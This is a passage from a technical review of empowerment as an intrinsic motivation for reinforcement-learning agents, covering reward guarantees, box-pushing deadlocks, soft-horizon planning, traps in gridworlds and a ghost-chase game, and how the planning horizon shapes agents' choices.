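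Standing in the central square with the key is a different state from standing there without it, and the agent can reach more futures from the first. Taking the key doesn't permanently rule anything out, since the agent can return it. "Central" in this work therefore refers to what the agent can reach, and holding an object can make the agent more central without moving it.

The detour to fetch the key requires planning as well as a good score, because the agent has to leave the central square. It learned to do this by maximising a discounted sum of scores with γ = 0.99. The same γ set the option horizon, which averaged about 99 steps in a grid of 25 squares. Ji and colleagues ran this world only at that setting, so the experiment does not show how short the horizon would have to be for the agent to ignore the key.

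### Potential and effective empowerment

All the scores so far measure potential empowerment. Capdepuy's *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010) distinguishes this from the control an agent actually exerts, because a capacity does not depend on the agent's controller. Ji and colleagues define effective empowerment for a given set of skills, which the agent picks among uniformly at random.

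Potential empowerment is the largest effective empowerment that any set of skills achieves from the same state. Choosing skills uniformly does not reduce empowerment if the skills form a continuous range, because the agent can devote a larger share of the range to a behaviour it should use more often. With a short list of skills, uniform choice can reduce it slightly. For example, suppose one skill always leads to outcome A, while another leads to B half of the time and otherwise to A. Using them equally often transmits 0.31 bits, while using the unreliable one 40 per cent of the time transmits 0.32 bits.

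In the grids, an agent that seeks potential empowerment waits in the well-connected state, but the skills that maximise effective empowerment lead away from it. Most large-scale methods for learning skills maximise only effective empowerment, from a given starting state, so the agent doesn't learn where to wait.

### What a high score guarantees about unknown rewards

Jung and colleagues argued informally that an agent that does not yet know its goal should wait in a central place, as a goalkeeper does before a penalty. Ji and colleagues later proved a version of this claim.

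The agent first learns a set of skills from its starting state. Then somebody draws a reward for every state at random, from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the agent picks the skill with the highest expected reward. The variance is the same for every state and equals the number of states, which keeps the results comparable if someone divides each state into smaller ones. Let J be the expected reward of the chosen skill, averaged over all the rewards that might be drawn. An agent with only one skill would have J = 0, so J measures what the choice is worth. The theorem is

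$$J(s) \;\ge\; \frac{I(Z;S_+)}{c\,\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

where I is the mutual information between the skill Z and the stopping state S₊. With I in bits, the guarantee is about 0.34 units of reward per bit.

The proof compares a single skill with the average of all skills. An agent that can take whichever of the two turns out better gains half the typical difference between them, which depends on how far apart their occupancies are. Skills that convey a lot of information must have occupancies that are far apart, so being able to choose must also be worthwhile for the agent.

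In the three-cell corridor at γ = 0.5, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.20 from the middle and 0.13 from an end, while the exact values are 0.73 and 0.58. The middle is the better place to wait, but the guarantee is less than a third of the agent's actual gain. In their test worlds, Ji and colleagues found that the bound became tighter as the agent's control became more reliable and looser as the number of possible outcomes grew.

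Eysenbach and colleagues had proved a different guarantee, for the worst possible reward instead of the average one. It assumes that the agent can adjust its occupancy directly, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change, an assumption they call somewhat unrealistic. They also showed that the skills cannot cover every task. Except in coincidental cases, the best set contains no more skills than there are states. A 5 × 5 grid with five actions therefore allows at most 25 skills, but it can have as many as 5²⁵ corners, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, and each corner is the best behaviour for some reward.

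### A higher score can mean less adaptability

The theorem gives a lower bound on J, and a state with a higher bound can still have a lower J. Ji and colleagues give an example with two starting states. From the first, the agent has two skills, each of which always reaches its own target. From the second, it has three skills, each of which reaches its own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two targets with probability 7/60.

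| | Two reliable outcomes | Three less reliable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.57 bits |
| Expected reward after choosing (J) | 0.80 | 0.95 |

An empowerment-seeking agent would go to the first state, although it could expect more reward from the second. Noise greatly reduces the information because the end state no longer identifies the skill. It reduces the expected reward less, and having three rewards to choose from more than makes up for the misses.

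The numbers depend partly on the variance of the rewards, which the example sets to the number of targets, 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. If the variances were equal, the first state would also have a slightly higher expected reward. The conclusion would still hold if the skills were slightly more reliable, because with equal variances, three outcomes give a higher expected reward than two whenever each skill succeeds with a probability above 7/9. At 0.8, for instance, the second state has the higher expected reward but only 0.66 bits of empowerment.

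The link fails more seriously when rewards favour certain states. The theorem assumes that every state is equally likely to matter. If rewards vary more in some directions than in others, the guarantee shrinks with the amount of variation in the least variable direction, and it can fall to zero. Suppose an agent has a thousand skills that lead to a thousand different rooms, but only the reward for stopping in the starting cell ever varies. Every skill leaves that cell on the first step, so all of them earn the same reward, and the agent gains nothing from choosing between them despite the high score. Jung and colleagues made a similar point about their pendulum. Maximising empowerment swings it upright, which doesn't help if the goal is to hold it at a slant.

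In continuous spaces, the guarantee fails even for smoothly varying rewards. Suppose the agent can reach any of 1,024 separate points, all within a centimetre of a common centre. At γ = 0.95, its empowerment is 9.5 bits. If the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 0.019. Adding more points within the same radius raises empowerment without limit but doesn't raise this bound.

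Jung and colleagues encountered a related problem when they computed scores for continuous worlds without noise. Almost every action sequence led to a slightly different state, so every starting state received the maximum score. They added a little random noise, which made nearby end states indistinguishable. In a grid, the cell size determines which nearby positions count as the same state, so a finer grid over the same room gives the agent more distinct outcomes.

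## What does such an agent do with boxes that can block its way?

In a maze without boxes, an agent that walks into a dead end can walk out again, so a bad move only wastes time. If the maze has movable boxes, the agent may make a push it can't undo. Box-pushing worlds therefore test whether an agent that seeks empowerment protects its options or merely prefers places that have many of them.

Empowerment is higher near a box that the agent can push, and at some horizons the agent keeps the box movable. But in the main experiment on this question, a shorter horizon led the agent to push the box into a doorway in nearly half of the outcomes.

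### Sokoban and deadlock

The rules of these worlds resemble those of Sokoban, a puzzle game that Hiroyuki Imabayashi created in 1981. The player must move every box in a warehouse onto a marked goal square. According to Junghanns and Schaeffer (2001), in *Sokoban*, this is hard because the player can push boxes but never pull them, and can push only one at a time. If a wall or a second box is in the way, the push has no effect.

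A box in a corner is stuck for good, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. This is the simplest deadlock, a position in which no sequence of moves can bring a box to where the player may need it. *PACE* (2026) contrasts Sokoban with sliding-tile puzzles, in which the player can reverse any mistake. Some moves in Sokoban can't be reversed, so the graph of its positions has one-way connections.

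Cazenave and Jouandeau's *Towards deadlock free Sokoban* lists two other basic deadlocks: a box against a border that has a corner at each end, and a pair of adjoining boxes along a wall. Neither is a deadlock if the goal squares lie in the right places. Many deadlocks are much larger. The researchers tested a greedy solver, which always pursued the position that looked closest to a solution. When it could recognise deadlocks of up to seven boxes, it failed to solve one level within a million positions. With deadlocks of eight boxes added to its tables, it solved the level after 1,414 positions.

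No quick general test for deadlock is known. According to *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026), the shortest solution to a level can be exponentially long, so even confirming that a level is solvable may take a very long search. A program can quickly find dead cells, from which a box could never reach a goal, by pulling an imaginary box outwards from each goal and listing the cells it can't reach from any of them.

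That method needs goal squares, which an empowerment-seeking agent doesn't have. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) also defines Sokoban's trap states as positions from which the player can no longer reach the goal. For an empowerment-seeking agent, a stuck box matters only because it leaves fewer outcomes to choose from. The two standards can conflict. If the last goal square is in a corner, pushing the last box there wins the game but ends the agent's control over that box, so an agent that only wanted to keep its options open would have a reason not to make the move.

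### A box in an open grid

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues put a single box in an infinite open grid and calculated five-step empowerment scores for the cells around it. The agent had five actions, including staying put, and sensed both its own position and the box's. In one version the box was fixed, and in the other the agent could push it. The counts in brackets follow from the log-count rule.

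| World | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 5.93 bits (61) | 5.93 bits (61) |
| Fixed box | 5.86 bits (58) | 5.93 bits (61) |
| Pushable box | 5.93 bits (61) | 7.79 bits (about 221) |

A fixed box keeps an agent right next to it from reaching three of the 61 cells it could otherwise reach. The agent loses the cell that the box occupies, and it loses the two farthest cells in the line behind the box because going around takes two extra steps.

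A pushable box doesn't reduce the number of cells the agent can reach, because the agent can push the box onwards and move into its cell. The box adds outcomes because the state includes its position, so the same final cell can count more than once if the box ends up in different places.

Suppose an agent can take two steps and a pushable box stands directly to its east. The agent can still reach the same 13 cells as in an open grid, but in three of them it can finish with the box either in its old place or one cell further east. One is its starting cell, since it can push the box and step back. The other two are the cells just north and south of where the box stood, which it can enter by going around the box or by pushing it and then stepping aside. That makes 16 outcomes, or 4 bits of empowerment, compared with 3.70 bits in the open grid. With a fixed box in the same place, the agent can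 reach only 11 cells, which gives 3.46 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment the same way for both boxes, so the difference comes entirely from the rules of the world. The difference does depend on the agent perceiving the box, a condition discussed in a later section.

The grid had no walls, however, so the box could never get stuck; the agent could always walk round it and push it back. The experiment therefore shows that a pushable box gives the agent more possible outcomes, but not whether the agent would avoid getting the box stuck. It does suggest that a deadlock would remove the extra outcomes that made the surrounding cells valuable, because a box in a corner is in effect a fixed box.

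The agent in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) lives in a three-dimensional world of earth blocks, partly inspired by Minecraft, and can pick up a neighbouring block if it isn't already carrying one. It chooses actions greedily, using an estimate of empowerment that counts the locations it can reach but not the arrangement of the blocks. *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013) reports that such an agent tunnels through the ground when earth hems it in, and that it also produced a stair-like structure. The agent clears its way readily because its score gives a block no value as something to move, whereas in the 2005 box world the box is both an obstacle and a source of options.

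### Pushing a box along a corridor

A corridor one cell wide shows how the option horizon determines when a greedy agent stops pushing a box. Suppose the agent stands directly behind the box, with a long empty corridor behind it. Ahead of the box are k free cells and then a wall. At each step the agent can move forward and push the box, move back, or stay. It can't get past the box, so it can't undo a push.

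In n steps the agent can push the box j times, where j can be any whole number from zero up to the smaller of k and n. The pushes take j steps and leave n − j steps for walking back. The agent can therefore finish right behind the box or up to n − j cells further back, which makes n − j + 1 possible positions. The total number of outcomes is

$$N = \sum_{j=0}^{\min(k,n)} (n-j+1)$$

For three steps and at least three free cells, the total is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. The table gives the totals and, in brackets, the scores in bits.

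| Free cells ahead of the box | 1-step horizon | 3-step horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 3 (1.58) | 10 (3.32) |
| 2 | 3 (1.58) | 9 (3.17) |
| 1 | 3 (1.58) | 7 (2.81) |
| 0 | 2 (1.00) | 4 (2.00) |

Each push reduces k by one. If k is greater than n, the push doesn't change the terms of the sum, so the score stays the same. If k is n or less, the sum loses its last term, and the agent has n − k + 1 fewer outcomes.

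An agent with a one-step horizon therefore avoids only the push that would put the box against the wall. An agent with a three-step horizon stops when three free cells remain ahead of the box. Staying there keeps all ten of its possible outcomes, while pushing again would leave nine and stepping back would leave eight.

Planning further ahead with the same scores would not change where the agent stops. Once there, it can keep its score forever by waiting, so it would gain nothing by continuing.

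With more than n free cells ahead, pushing and waiting give an n-step agent the same score, so its behaviour depends on how the program breaks ties. In a corridor with 20 free cells, a three-step agent might push the box 17 cells without changing its score, even though each push is permanent. With a 20-step horizon, the same agent would not make the first push.

That refusal would rest on a very small difference. At a horizon of 20 steps, the first push reduces the number of outcomes from 231 to 230, or by about 0.006 bits. A greedy agent with exact scores acts on any difference, but an agent with estimated scores could easily miss this one. The loss grows as the box nears the wall, and the last push would cost the same agent 20 outcomes. (Some other methods penalise irreversible pushes directly, and a later section covers them.)

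### Soft-horizon empowerment

The corridor agent compares states one step ahead and gives a low score to a state with a stuck box. An agent that ranks whole action sequences by where they end doesn't penalize stuck boxes this way, because it counts an end state with a stuck box as much as any other. Anthony (2017), in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, points out that two states can therefore score the same even if one leads only to dead ends and the other to states with still more options.

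Anthony and colleagues introduced soft-horizon empowerment in 2014 to deal with this. They compared it to the way a person plans in a game, examining a few moves precisely and having only a hazy idea of what follows. The method divides the future into two parts. The agent chooses among sequences of n actions, and it judges them by a forecast of what it could do in m further steps, the second horizon. The full procedure has six steps:

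1. List the states that the agent can reach in n steps, and keep one action sequence for each.
2. Extend every kept sequence with every possible sequence of m more actions.
3. Run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on the extended sequences to find how often the agent should use each one to reach the channel capacity over all n + m steps.
4. For each n-step sequence, average the distributions of end states over all its extensions, with equal weight for each:

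$$p(s_{t+n+m} \mid a^n) = \frac{1}{|A^m|}\sum_{a^m} p(s_{t+n+m} \mid a^n, a^m)$$

5. Sort the n-step sequences into groups, so that sequences with similar averaged futures go together.
6. From each group, keep the sequence with the largest forecast:

$$F(a^n) = \sum_{a^m} I(a^n, a^m;\, S_{t+n+m})$$

The averaging in step 4 distinguishes the method from simply using a longer horizon. The agent chooses only the first n actions, and the remaining m steps describe the options each choice leaves open. With an ordinary horizon of n + m steps, it would choose sequences of n + m actions.

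Step 5 uses the information bottleneck, a method that replaces a detailed variable with a coarser one and keeps as much as possible of what it reveals about something else. The detailed variable here is the action sequence, the coarser one is the group G, and the agent wants to retain information about the end state. The program looks for the assignment that minimises

$$I(G; A^n) - \beta\, I(G; S_{t+n+m})$$

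The first term rewards simple groupings, the second rewards informative ones, and β sets the balance between them. Anthony and colleagues used β = 3. Since the result depends on a random start, they ran the algorithm 200 times on each occasion and used the best result. They called the groups strategies and chose the number of strategies by hand.

The forecast in step 6 uses the probabilities from step 3. The full formula also weights each sequence by how firmly it belongs to its group, but in these games each sequence usually belongs to only one group. As before, without noise, each end state gets an equal share of the total score, which is divided among the sequences that reach it.

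For example, suppose an agent stands in cell 2 of a long corridor whose closed end is cell 1. It can go left, stay or go right, and n and m are both one step. It can reach four cells in two steps, so the total score is 2 bits, and each cell contributes half a bit.

| First action | Cells within reach after one more step | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Left, into the dead end | 1, 2 | 0.50 bits |
| Stay | 1, 2, 3 | 0.58 bits |
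| Right | 2, 3, 4 | 0.92 bits |

The three actions would tie at 0.53 bits each without the second step, which ranks the move into the dead end last. If the experimenter allows two groups, "left" and "stay" form one, because merging them loses the least information about the final cell. The agent then keeps "stay" from that group and "right" from the other, and discards "left", which leads into the dead end.

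The example also shows that the forecast differs from the ordinary empowerment of the resulting state. After either "stay" or "right", the agent can reach three cells in one step, so the two resulting states have equal one-step empowerment. But "right" has a much higher forecast, because no other first action can lead to cell 4. The method still favours futures that other plans cannot reach, and permanent box pushes create such futures.

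The forecast takes a lot of computation because the number of extensions in step 2 grows exponentially with m. With four actions, each sequence has 64 extensions for m = 3 and 1,024 for m = 5.

### A box in front of a doorway

Anthony and colleagues tested the method in a simplified Sokoban world with no goal squares. The agent is in a room with a box blocking the doorway. The agent has four actions and cannot stay put. The researchers expected that most people, if told to make four moves before learning their task, would first consider moving the box out of the way.

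They set n to 4, which gives 256 possible action sequences, and let the agent keep two of them. They chose two partly to see whether the agent would find both ways of clearing the door, pushing the box left and pushing it right. They ran the algorithm 1,000 times and recorded where the agent and the box ended up.

With a second horizon of three steps, the box was beside the doorway in 48.1 per cent of the final states. In another 47.2 per cent, the agent had pushed the box into the doorway, which Anthony and colleagues note blocks the agent's own way through. The remaining states were almost identical, with the agent one cell away from the box.

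The nearly even split does not mean that the agent valued the two outcomes equally. The algorithm grouped the leftward and rightward pushes together because they lead to similar futures, which left the second group free for a different strategy. The agent keeps one sequence from each group, so two groups with different outcomes would produce a split close to half and half even if one outcome had a much higher forecast.

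The grouping step may even make the agent less cautious. Pushing the box into the doorway leads to few of the same possible futures as pushing it sideways, so the bottleneck tends to put the two pushes in separate groups. The agent then has to keep a sequence from each group. Allowing only one sequence would have shown which outcome the agent preferred, but Anthony and colleagues did not report that test for the doorway.

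With a second horizon of five steps, the result changed almost completely, and the box was still in its original place in 92.7 per cent of the final states. The agent could reach 38 states (5.25 bits) from the cell below the untouched box, but only 31 (4.95 bits) after clearing the doorway to either side. Anthony and colleagues explain that the agent now prefers to keep both directions available, whereas clearing the doorway would commit it to one.

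The two extra steps probably matter because an agent below the box needs three steps to push it sideways: one to the side, one up and one for the push. That uses the whole forecast when m = 3 but leaves two steps when m = 5. The agent can use those two steps to do different things after pushing the box either way, so keeping both directions available produces many more outcomes.

These results are mixed evidence that empowerment makes an agent refuse to block its own way. With the shorter horizon, the box ended up in the doorway in almost half of the outcomes. With the longer horizon, the agent avoided a permanent push by leaving the box alone, but the untouched box also blocked the doorway, so the agent stayed in its room. By the researchers' standard of what people would do, the longer horizon made the agent's behaviour worse.

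A long horizon can therefore also keep the agent from ever using the options it preserves. The experiment ended after one four-step sequence, so it does not show what the agent would have done next. But if the agent repeated the procedure from the cell below the box, it would again compare 38 states with 31 and probably leave the box alone. It could keep the option of opening the door indefinitely without using it. The corridor agent with a 20-step horizon has the same problem, since it protects the box's freedom of movement by never moving it.

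Anthony later called the difference between the two settings a tactical change that was "still sensible", and contrasted it with a betting game in which the horizon clearly mattered. In that game, a gambler with a 40 per cent chance of winning each bet tries to build up a balance of 16 units. With n = 1 and m = 2, the method chose an optimal bet for 9 of the 15 possible starting balances. With m = 3, it matched a strategy that mathematicians had already proved optimal. Some bets are plainly better than others because the gambler has a target, but the agent at the doorway has no task, so whether it should clear the door or wait depends on what somebody asks it to do later and how soon.

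### Three boxes in side rooms

Anthony and colleagues' second, harder experiment tested whether the agent could rescue boxes. Three boxes began in small side rooms. Each box had only one path out, and a wrong push could trap it permanently. The researchers set n to 14 and m to 5 and let the agent keep four sequences.

Four actions over 14 steps give about 268 million possible sequences, but these lead to only 229 different end states. Only 13 of the sequences fully recover a box, six for the first box, six for the second and one for the third. The second box could not get through its doorway in 14 steps, so its "full" recovery means as far as it could go in that time. Partial recovery means stopping one step short of full recovery. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which the kept sequences included a recovery.

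| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 81% | 43% | 69% |
| Full or partial recovery | 93% | 53% | 82% |

In 35 per cent of the runs, the four sequences included full recoveries of all three boxes, and in 58 per cent they included full recoveries of at least two. Together with the rates in the table, these figures imply that every run recovered at least one. The four sequences are alternatives from the same starting position, so a run that "retrieves" all three boxes has found a separate plan for each, not a way to free them one after another.

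The first step of the algorithm keeps only one sequence for each of the 229 end states, so the agent's task is easier than finding 13 sequences among 268 million. If the agent picked four end states at random, it would recover the third box in about 2 per cent of runs. It would recover each of the others in at most 10 per cent, even if all six successful sequences for a box ended in different states. The observed rates of 43 to 81 per cent are far above chance, so the forecast and the grouping help to pick out the recoveries.

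Grouping the plans is probably more useful here than at the doorway. Moving one box leads to quite different futures from moving another, so the plans for different boxes tend to fall into different groups, and the agent doesn't use all four of its choices on the easiest box. The algorithm selected a set with a plan for each box in only about a third of the runs, although Anthony and colleagues wrote that it "reliably selects" such a set.

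The experiment gives less evidence about whether the agent avoids deadlock. In every run, the kept sequences moved all three boxes, including those they failed to recover. Some of those moves may have left a box permanently stuck, and the paper does not report how often this happened. That number would most directly measure whether the agent avoids bad pushes, because an agent can find the one good path for a box in one plan and get another box stuck in the next.

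The researchers also chose the length of the plans. They set n to 14, the number of steps they say each rescue requires. The agent least often recovered the box that needed more steps to get out, and they took this as a sign of how important a long enough horizon is.

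## How does the horizon decide whether the agent sees a trap?

A stuck box removes some of the agent's options, but a trap can remove nearly all of them. A trap is a state or region that is easy to enter but from which the agent can never regain the options it had. The simplest trap is a single state. In an example from *Active Inference* (2026), an agent can go left, go right or first consult a cue. Its empowerment is 1 bit at the start and 0 bits once it has gone right and found cheese. The paper therefore describes a trap as a low-empowerment state.

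Many traps, however, leave the agent some room to move, so they score well above zero. Whether such a trap scores lower than the world outside depends on how many steps the experimenter counts.

### A hatch in a corridor

Suppose an agent stands in a long corridor, one cell wide, beside a hatch in the south wall. It can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. If it steps south, it drops through the hatch into the centre of a sealed 5 × 5 room and cannot climb back.

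From the cell by the hatch, the agent can reach 2n + 1 corridor cells in n steps. It can also drop on the first step and spend the other n − 1 steps in the room, which adds every room cell within n − 1 steps of the centre. After dropping, it can reach only the room cells within n steps of the centre. The last column of the table shows how the count would change if a ladder led from the centre of the room back to the hatch. Scores in bits are in brackets.

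| Option horizon | By the hatch | In the sealed room | In the room, with a ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 (2.00) | 5 (2.32) | 6 (2.58) |
| 2 steps | 10 (3.32) | 13 (3.70) | 16 (4.00) |
| 3 steps | 20 (4.32) | 21 (4.39) | 26 (4.70) |
| 4 steps | 30 (4.91) | 25 (4.64) | 32 (5.00) |

A greedy agent drops into the sealed room at horizons of one, two and three steps, and refuses at four steps or more. At three steps it would drop with or without a ladder. At four steps it would drop only if there were a ladder, so this is the shortest horizon at which being unable to return changes what the agent does. (At five steps or more it would stay out even with a ladder, because the cell by the hatch would then have two more outcomes than the room.)

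When the agent drops into the room, it gains the room cells exactly n steps from the centre, which were just out of reach, and loses all 2n + 1 corridor cells. With a three-step horizon, it gains eight cells and loses seven. With a four-step horizon, it gains only the four corners and loses nine.

A larger trap takes a longer horizon to detect, because the agent needs more steps to run out of new cells inside it. If the room under the same hatch were 21 × 21, a greedy agent would drop through it at every horizon up to 13 steps and refuse at horizons of 14 or more.

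The example also shows a problem with defining a trap by its low score. The sealed room scores higher than the corridor with a three-step horizon and lower with a four-step horizon, although the hatch is irreversible in both cases.

### Why a longer plan does not help

An agent with three-step scores drops into the room even if it plans further ahead instead of acting greedily. The room gives it 4.39 bits on every step for as long as it stays there, while the best corridor cell, next to the hatch, gives 4.32. The total is therefore higher in the room whatever the discount factor.

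*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) uses separate symbols for the probe horizon n, which is the length of the action sequences that determine the score, and the reward horizon N, which is the number of steps over which the agent collects scores. For very long runs, it uses the average score per step. In the hatch example with n = 3, this average is also higher in the room, so even an unlimited N would not keep the agent out of it.

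The planner's model includes the fact that the agent can't leave the room, but the planner applies no separate penalty for this. It adds up three-step scores, and the room scores higher than the corridor. Planning can lead an agent through a low-scoring region to a better one, but it can't correct scores that rank the trap above the corridor.

Salge and colleagues warn in their survey that "some disastrous 'cliff'" may lie just outside the horizon. In the hatch example, the agent is already beside the drop and its horizon includes part of the room, but the horizon is still too short for the agent to see how little there is inside.

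### Pursuing ghosts in a maze

Anthony and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon in a game based on Pac-Man, in the same 2014 paper as their box-pushing experiments. They removed the pills and scoring, leaving only a player in a maze with three ghosts that hunt it. They did not give the player the goal of staying alive, but measured how many steps it survived.

At each step the player moves first, and it can stay in place only by walking into a wall. Each ghost then takes the shortest route to the player's new position and chooses at random between equally short routes. A ghost counts a route as eight steps longer if another ghost is already on it. This penalty makes the ghosts close in from several sides instead of following one another in a chain, which the player could easily escape. The researchers used three ghosts because a player facing four usually died too soon for them to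 compare the settings.

The player chooses moves by the soft-horizon method, which ranks sequences of n actions by a forecast of what could follow in m further steps. It keeps only one sequence, so unlike at the doorway, the grouping step can't make it keep a second, different plan. The player also knows the rule the ghosts follow and samples four of their possible future positions for each of its moves. So its foresight is limited mainly by how many steps it looks ahead, although the sampling can miss some of the ghosts' moves.

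Anthony and colleagues tried every combination of n from 1 to 4 and m from 0 to 4. For each combination, they ran 100 games from each of three starting positions, for a total of 6,000 games.

With m = 0, the player did not try to avoid the ghosts, and they caught it easily. Raising n from 1 to 4 made no difference. The player survived longer with m = 1, and longer still with each further increase in m. When m was at least 1, a larger n generally helped too.

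The researchers concluded from the detailed results for one starting position that the player needs a combined horizon of three to four steps to survive. Beyond that, longer second horizons tended to help, but the gains levelled off at larger values of n. The setting n = 2 did better than this trend would suggest, which the researchers attributed to the layout of the maze and one of the starting positions. Small differences between neighbouring settings may therefore not carry over to other mazes.

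The player also often moved back and forth between two cells until a nearby ghost was directly behind it, and then kept the ghost there, unless other ghosts were close enough to surround it. Anthony and colleagues explain that a ghost directly behind the player is completely predictable, which gives the player more control over the state of the game. The player can also let the ghost catch it at any time, which adds one more outcome it can bring about. A person who wanted to survive would probably not keep a ghost that close, so the habit shows that the player was protecting its control over the game rather than its life as such.

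### Why different rules treat death differently

The result for m = 0 seems to contradict the 2005 maze paper, in which Klyubin and colleagues expected empowerment to account for a predator because a dead agent scores zero. Anthony and colleagues used the same idea. Their game has no special death state, but a captured player can no longer move and so has no control over what follows.

The two accounts are consistent because one concerns a player that is already dead, which has zero empowerment, and the other concerns a living player, for whom death is still one possible outcome.

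Suppose a player must move either left, where a ghost will catch it, or right, to a junction from which it can move to any of three cells. The table compares three ways of ranking these two actions. The comparison leaves out the ghosts' later moves.

| Ranking rule | Left, into the ghost | Right, to the junction |
|---|---|---|
| One-step score of the next state | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Contribution of the action (n = 1, m = 0) | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
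| Forecast (n = 1, m = 1) | 0.50 bits | 1.50 bits |

The first rule is greedy stepping, in which the player moves to whichever state has the most futures. The player has one future if dead and three at the junction, so it goes right.

The second rule divides the present score among the actions. The two end states give 1 bit in total, and each action accounts for half of it. The rule scores "dead on the left" and "alive on the right" equally because they are equally easy to tell apart. A larger n adds more end states, some with a live player and some with a dead one, but the rule still doesn't measure what the player could do next, so raising n alone brought no gain.

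The third rule extends one step beyond the end of the sequence. This gives four end states, each contributing half a bit, and three of them follow from going right. With each further step, a live player can usually reach more states, while a dead player still has only one. Being cornered probably takes more steps to detect than being caught, since a cornered player can still move for a while. That would explain why a combined horizon of two steps was not enough.

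With m = 0, the score is equivalent to standard empowerment, as Anthony and colleagues say, but the agent doesn't act on it in the usual way. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) points out that the distribution that achieves the channel capacity may include many action sequences with bad outcomes, which a greedy agent need not carry out. The Pac-Man experiment did not include a greedy player, so its result for m = 0 is evidence against ranking sequences by their contribution, not against empowerment in general.

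Schneider and colleagues compared a similar pair of rules in a grid without predators. They first trained some agents to follow the capacity-achieving distribution and others to seek high-scoring states, then trained both kinds to reach goal cells. Both learned faster than agents without the first stage, and those that had sought high-scoring states learned fastest. The choice of rule affected only learning speed in that grid, but near a predator it can determine whether the agent survives.

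In their tree-search paper, Salge and colleagues also try a variant that counts the states an action sequence passes through as well as its end state. If two sequences both end in death, the agent favours the one that passes through more states before death.

### Traps that the forecast misses

A second horizon protects the player from ghosts because a dead player has only one possible future. It protects less well against a trap with plenty of room inside, because the forecast favours irreversible steps into the trap, just as it favours permanent box pushes.

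The hatch shows how strong this effect can be. With n = 1 and m = 4, the agent can reach 36 states in five steps, for a total score of 5.17 bits. If the sequences that end in the same state share its credit equally, dropping through the hatch has a forecast of 2.40 bits, while none of the other four actions has more than 1.4. The agent therefore drops, although a greedy agent with a four-step score would not. A much longer second horizon would reverse the choice, because the number of reachable corridor cells keeps growing while the room has only 25 cells.

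Anthony and colleagues' own results include a similar case. A player starts on top of a wall between two rooms. It can step off into the east or west room, but it can't get back onto the wall or walk along it. The researchers set both n and m to 2 and let the player keep one sequence.

In all 1,000 runs the player left the wall and went two cells into a room, choosing the eastern room in 51.8 per cent of runs and the western room in the rest. A simple mobility rule, run for comparison, left the player on the wall in 34.2 per cent of runs. This rule picks the plan with the highest average number of reachable positions and breaks ties at random.

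Anthony and colleagues attribute the difference to how their method forecasts future empowerment. Stepping off the wall permanently cuts the player off from one of the two rooms, though they do not discuss this as a loss. Whether a greedy player would make the same choice depends on its horizon. The player has four actions and no "stay" action, but it stays in place if it walks into a wall or tries to move north or south along the top of one. If the rooms are large enough, the log-count rule gives the following numbers of reachable cells.

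| Option horizon | On the wall | On the floor of a room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 | 4 |
| 2 steps | 9 | 9 |
| 3 steps | 19 | 16 |

A greedy player with a one-step score would step off the wall. With a two-step score, its choice would depend on how the program breaks ties, and with a three-step score it would stay on the wall, where it could still choose between the rooms. The soft-horizon player looked four steps ahead in total and stepped off every time, so horizon length alone does not determine whether an agent avoids an irreversible step.

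### How experimenters choose the number of steps

Jung and colleagues set the horizon, n, informally for each experiment. They write that a single step is usually too short to give meaningful scores, but they found short horizons sufficient for their control tasks. *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control* (Guckelsberger and Polani, 2014) treats n as a simulation parameter and calls it the agent's "mental horizon". The agents in these simulations can die, compete for a resource that may be scarce, and greedily choose the action with the highest expected score. The horizon here affects which shortages an agent can anticipate.

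Anthony and colleagues doubt that one fixed horizon n suits a whole world, because different places may need different horizons. They hoped the soft horizon would remove the need to choose n in advance, but it required two numbers instead of one, and the player's survival depended on both.

A horizon that is too short can make a trap score higher than its surroundings, as in the hatch example. The agent cannot detect this from its scores, because they are correct for that horizon. The experimenter can find the right horizon only by knowing roughly how large the traps are or by watching the agent fall into one.

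Lengthening the horizon quickly increases the computation needed. In earlier work with a world of movable blocks, Salge and colleagues looked 15 steps ahead with 12 actions per step, which gives about 15 quadrillion sequences, so they scored a random sample. In the 2018 paper they report that the sample sometimes missed large gains that depended on a few specific moves at the start, such as those needed to cross a bridge. With 12 actions, a random sequence has one chance in about 249,000 of beginning with five particular moves. A sampled 15-step horizon can therefore act like a much shorter one, because it misses places that are hard to reach.

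Their tree search reduces the problem by focusing more on opening moves that have already led to new states. One version gives extra weight to moves that lead to states no other opening move has reached, such as a step through a doorway when all the other moves keep the agent in the same room.

Adding up the scores for many horizons, as Schneider and colleagues do, can also help with traps. With their discount factor of 0.95, the cell by the hatch has a higher total than the room if the sum includes horizons up to at least six steps. With a factor of 0.5, the short horizons dominate and the room has the higher total, however many horizons are included. The factor mattered little in their grid, where the agent could reach almost any cell from almost any other, but near a trap it could determine whether the agent goes in.

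At very long horizons, saturation removes the differences in empowerment between cells that the agent can travel between freely, as in an ordinary maze, but not between the two sides of a one-way door. From outside a trap, the agent can go in and reach everything it could reach from inside. In a finite world without noise, where the agent can stay put and the horizon is long enough, empowerment is therefore always lower in the trap than at the place from which the agent enters it.

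For example, suppose the hatch leads from a connected maze of 100 cells instead of an endless corridor. At a horizon of 125 steps, every cell in the maze scores log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits, and every cell in the sealed room scores log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. A greedy agent would never drop through the hatch, but it would also have no reason to leave a dead end.

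## How do noise and limited perception change which places it prefers?

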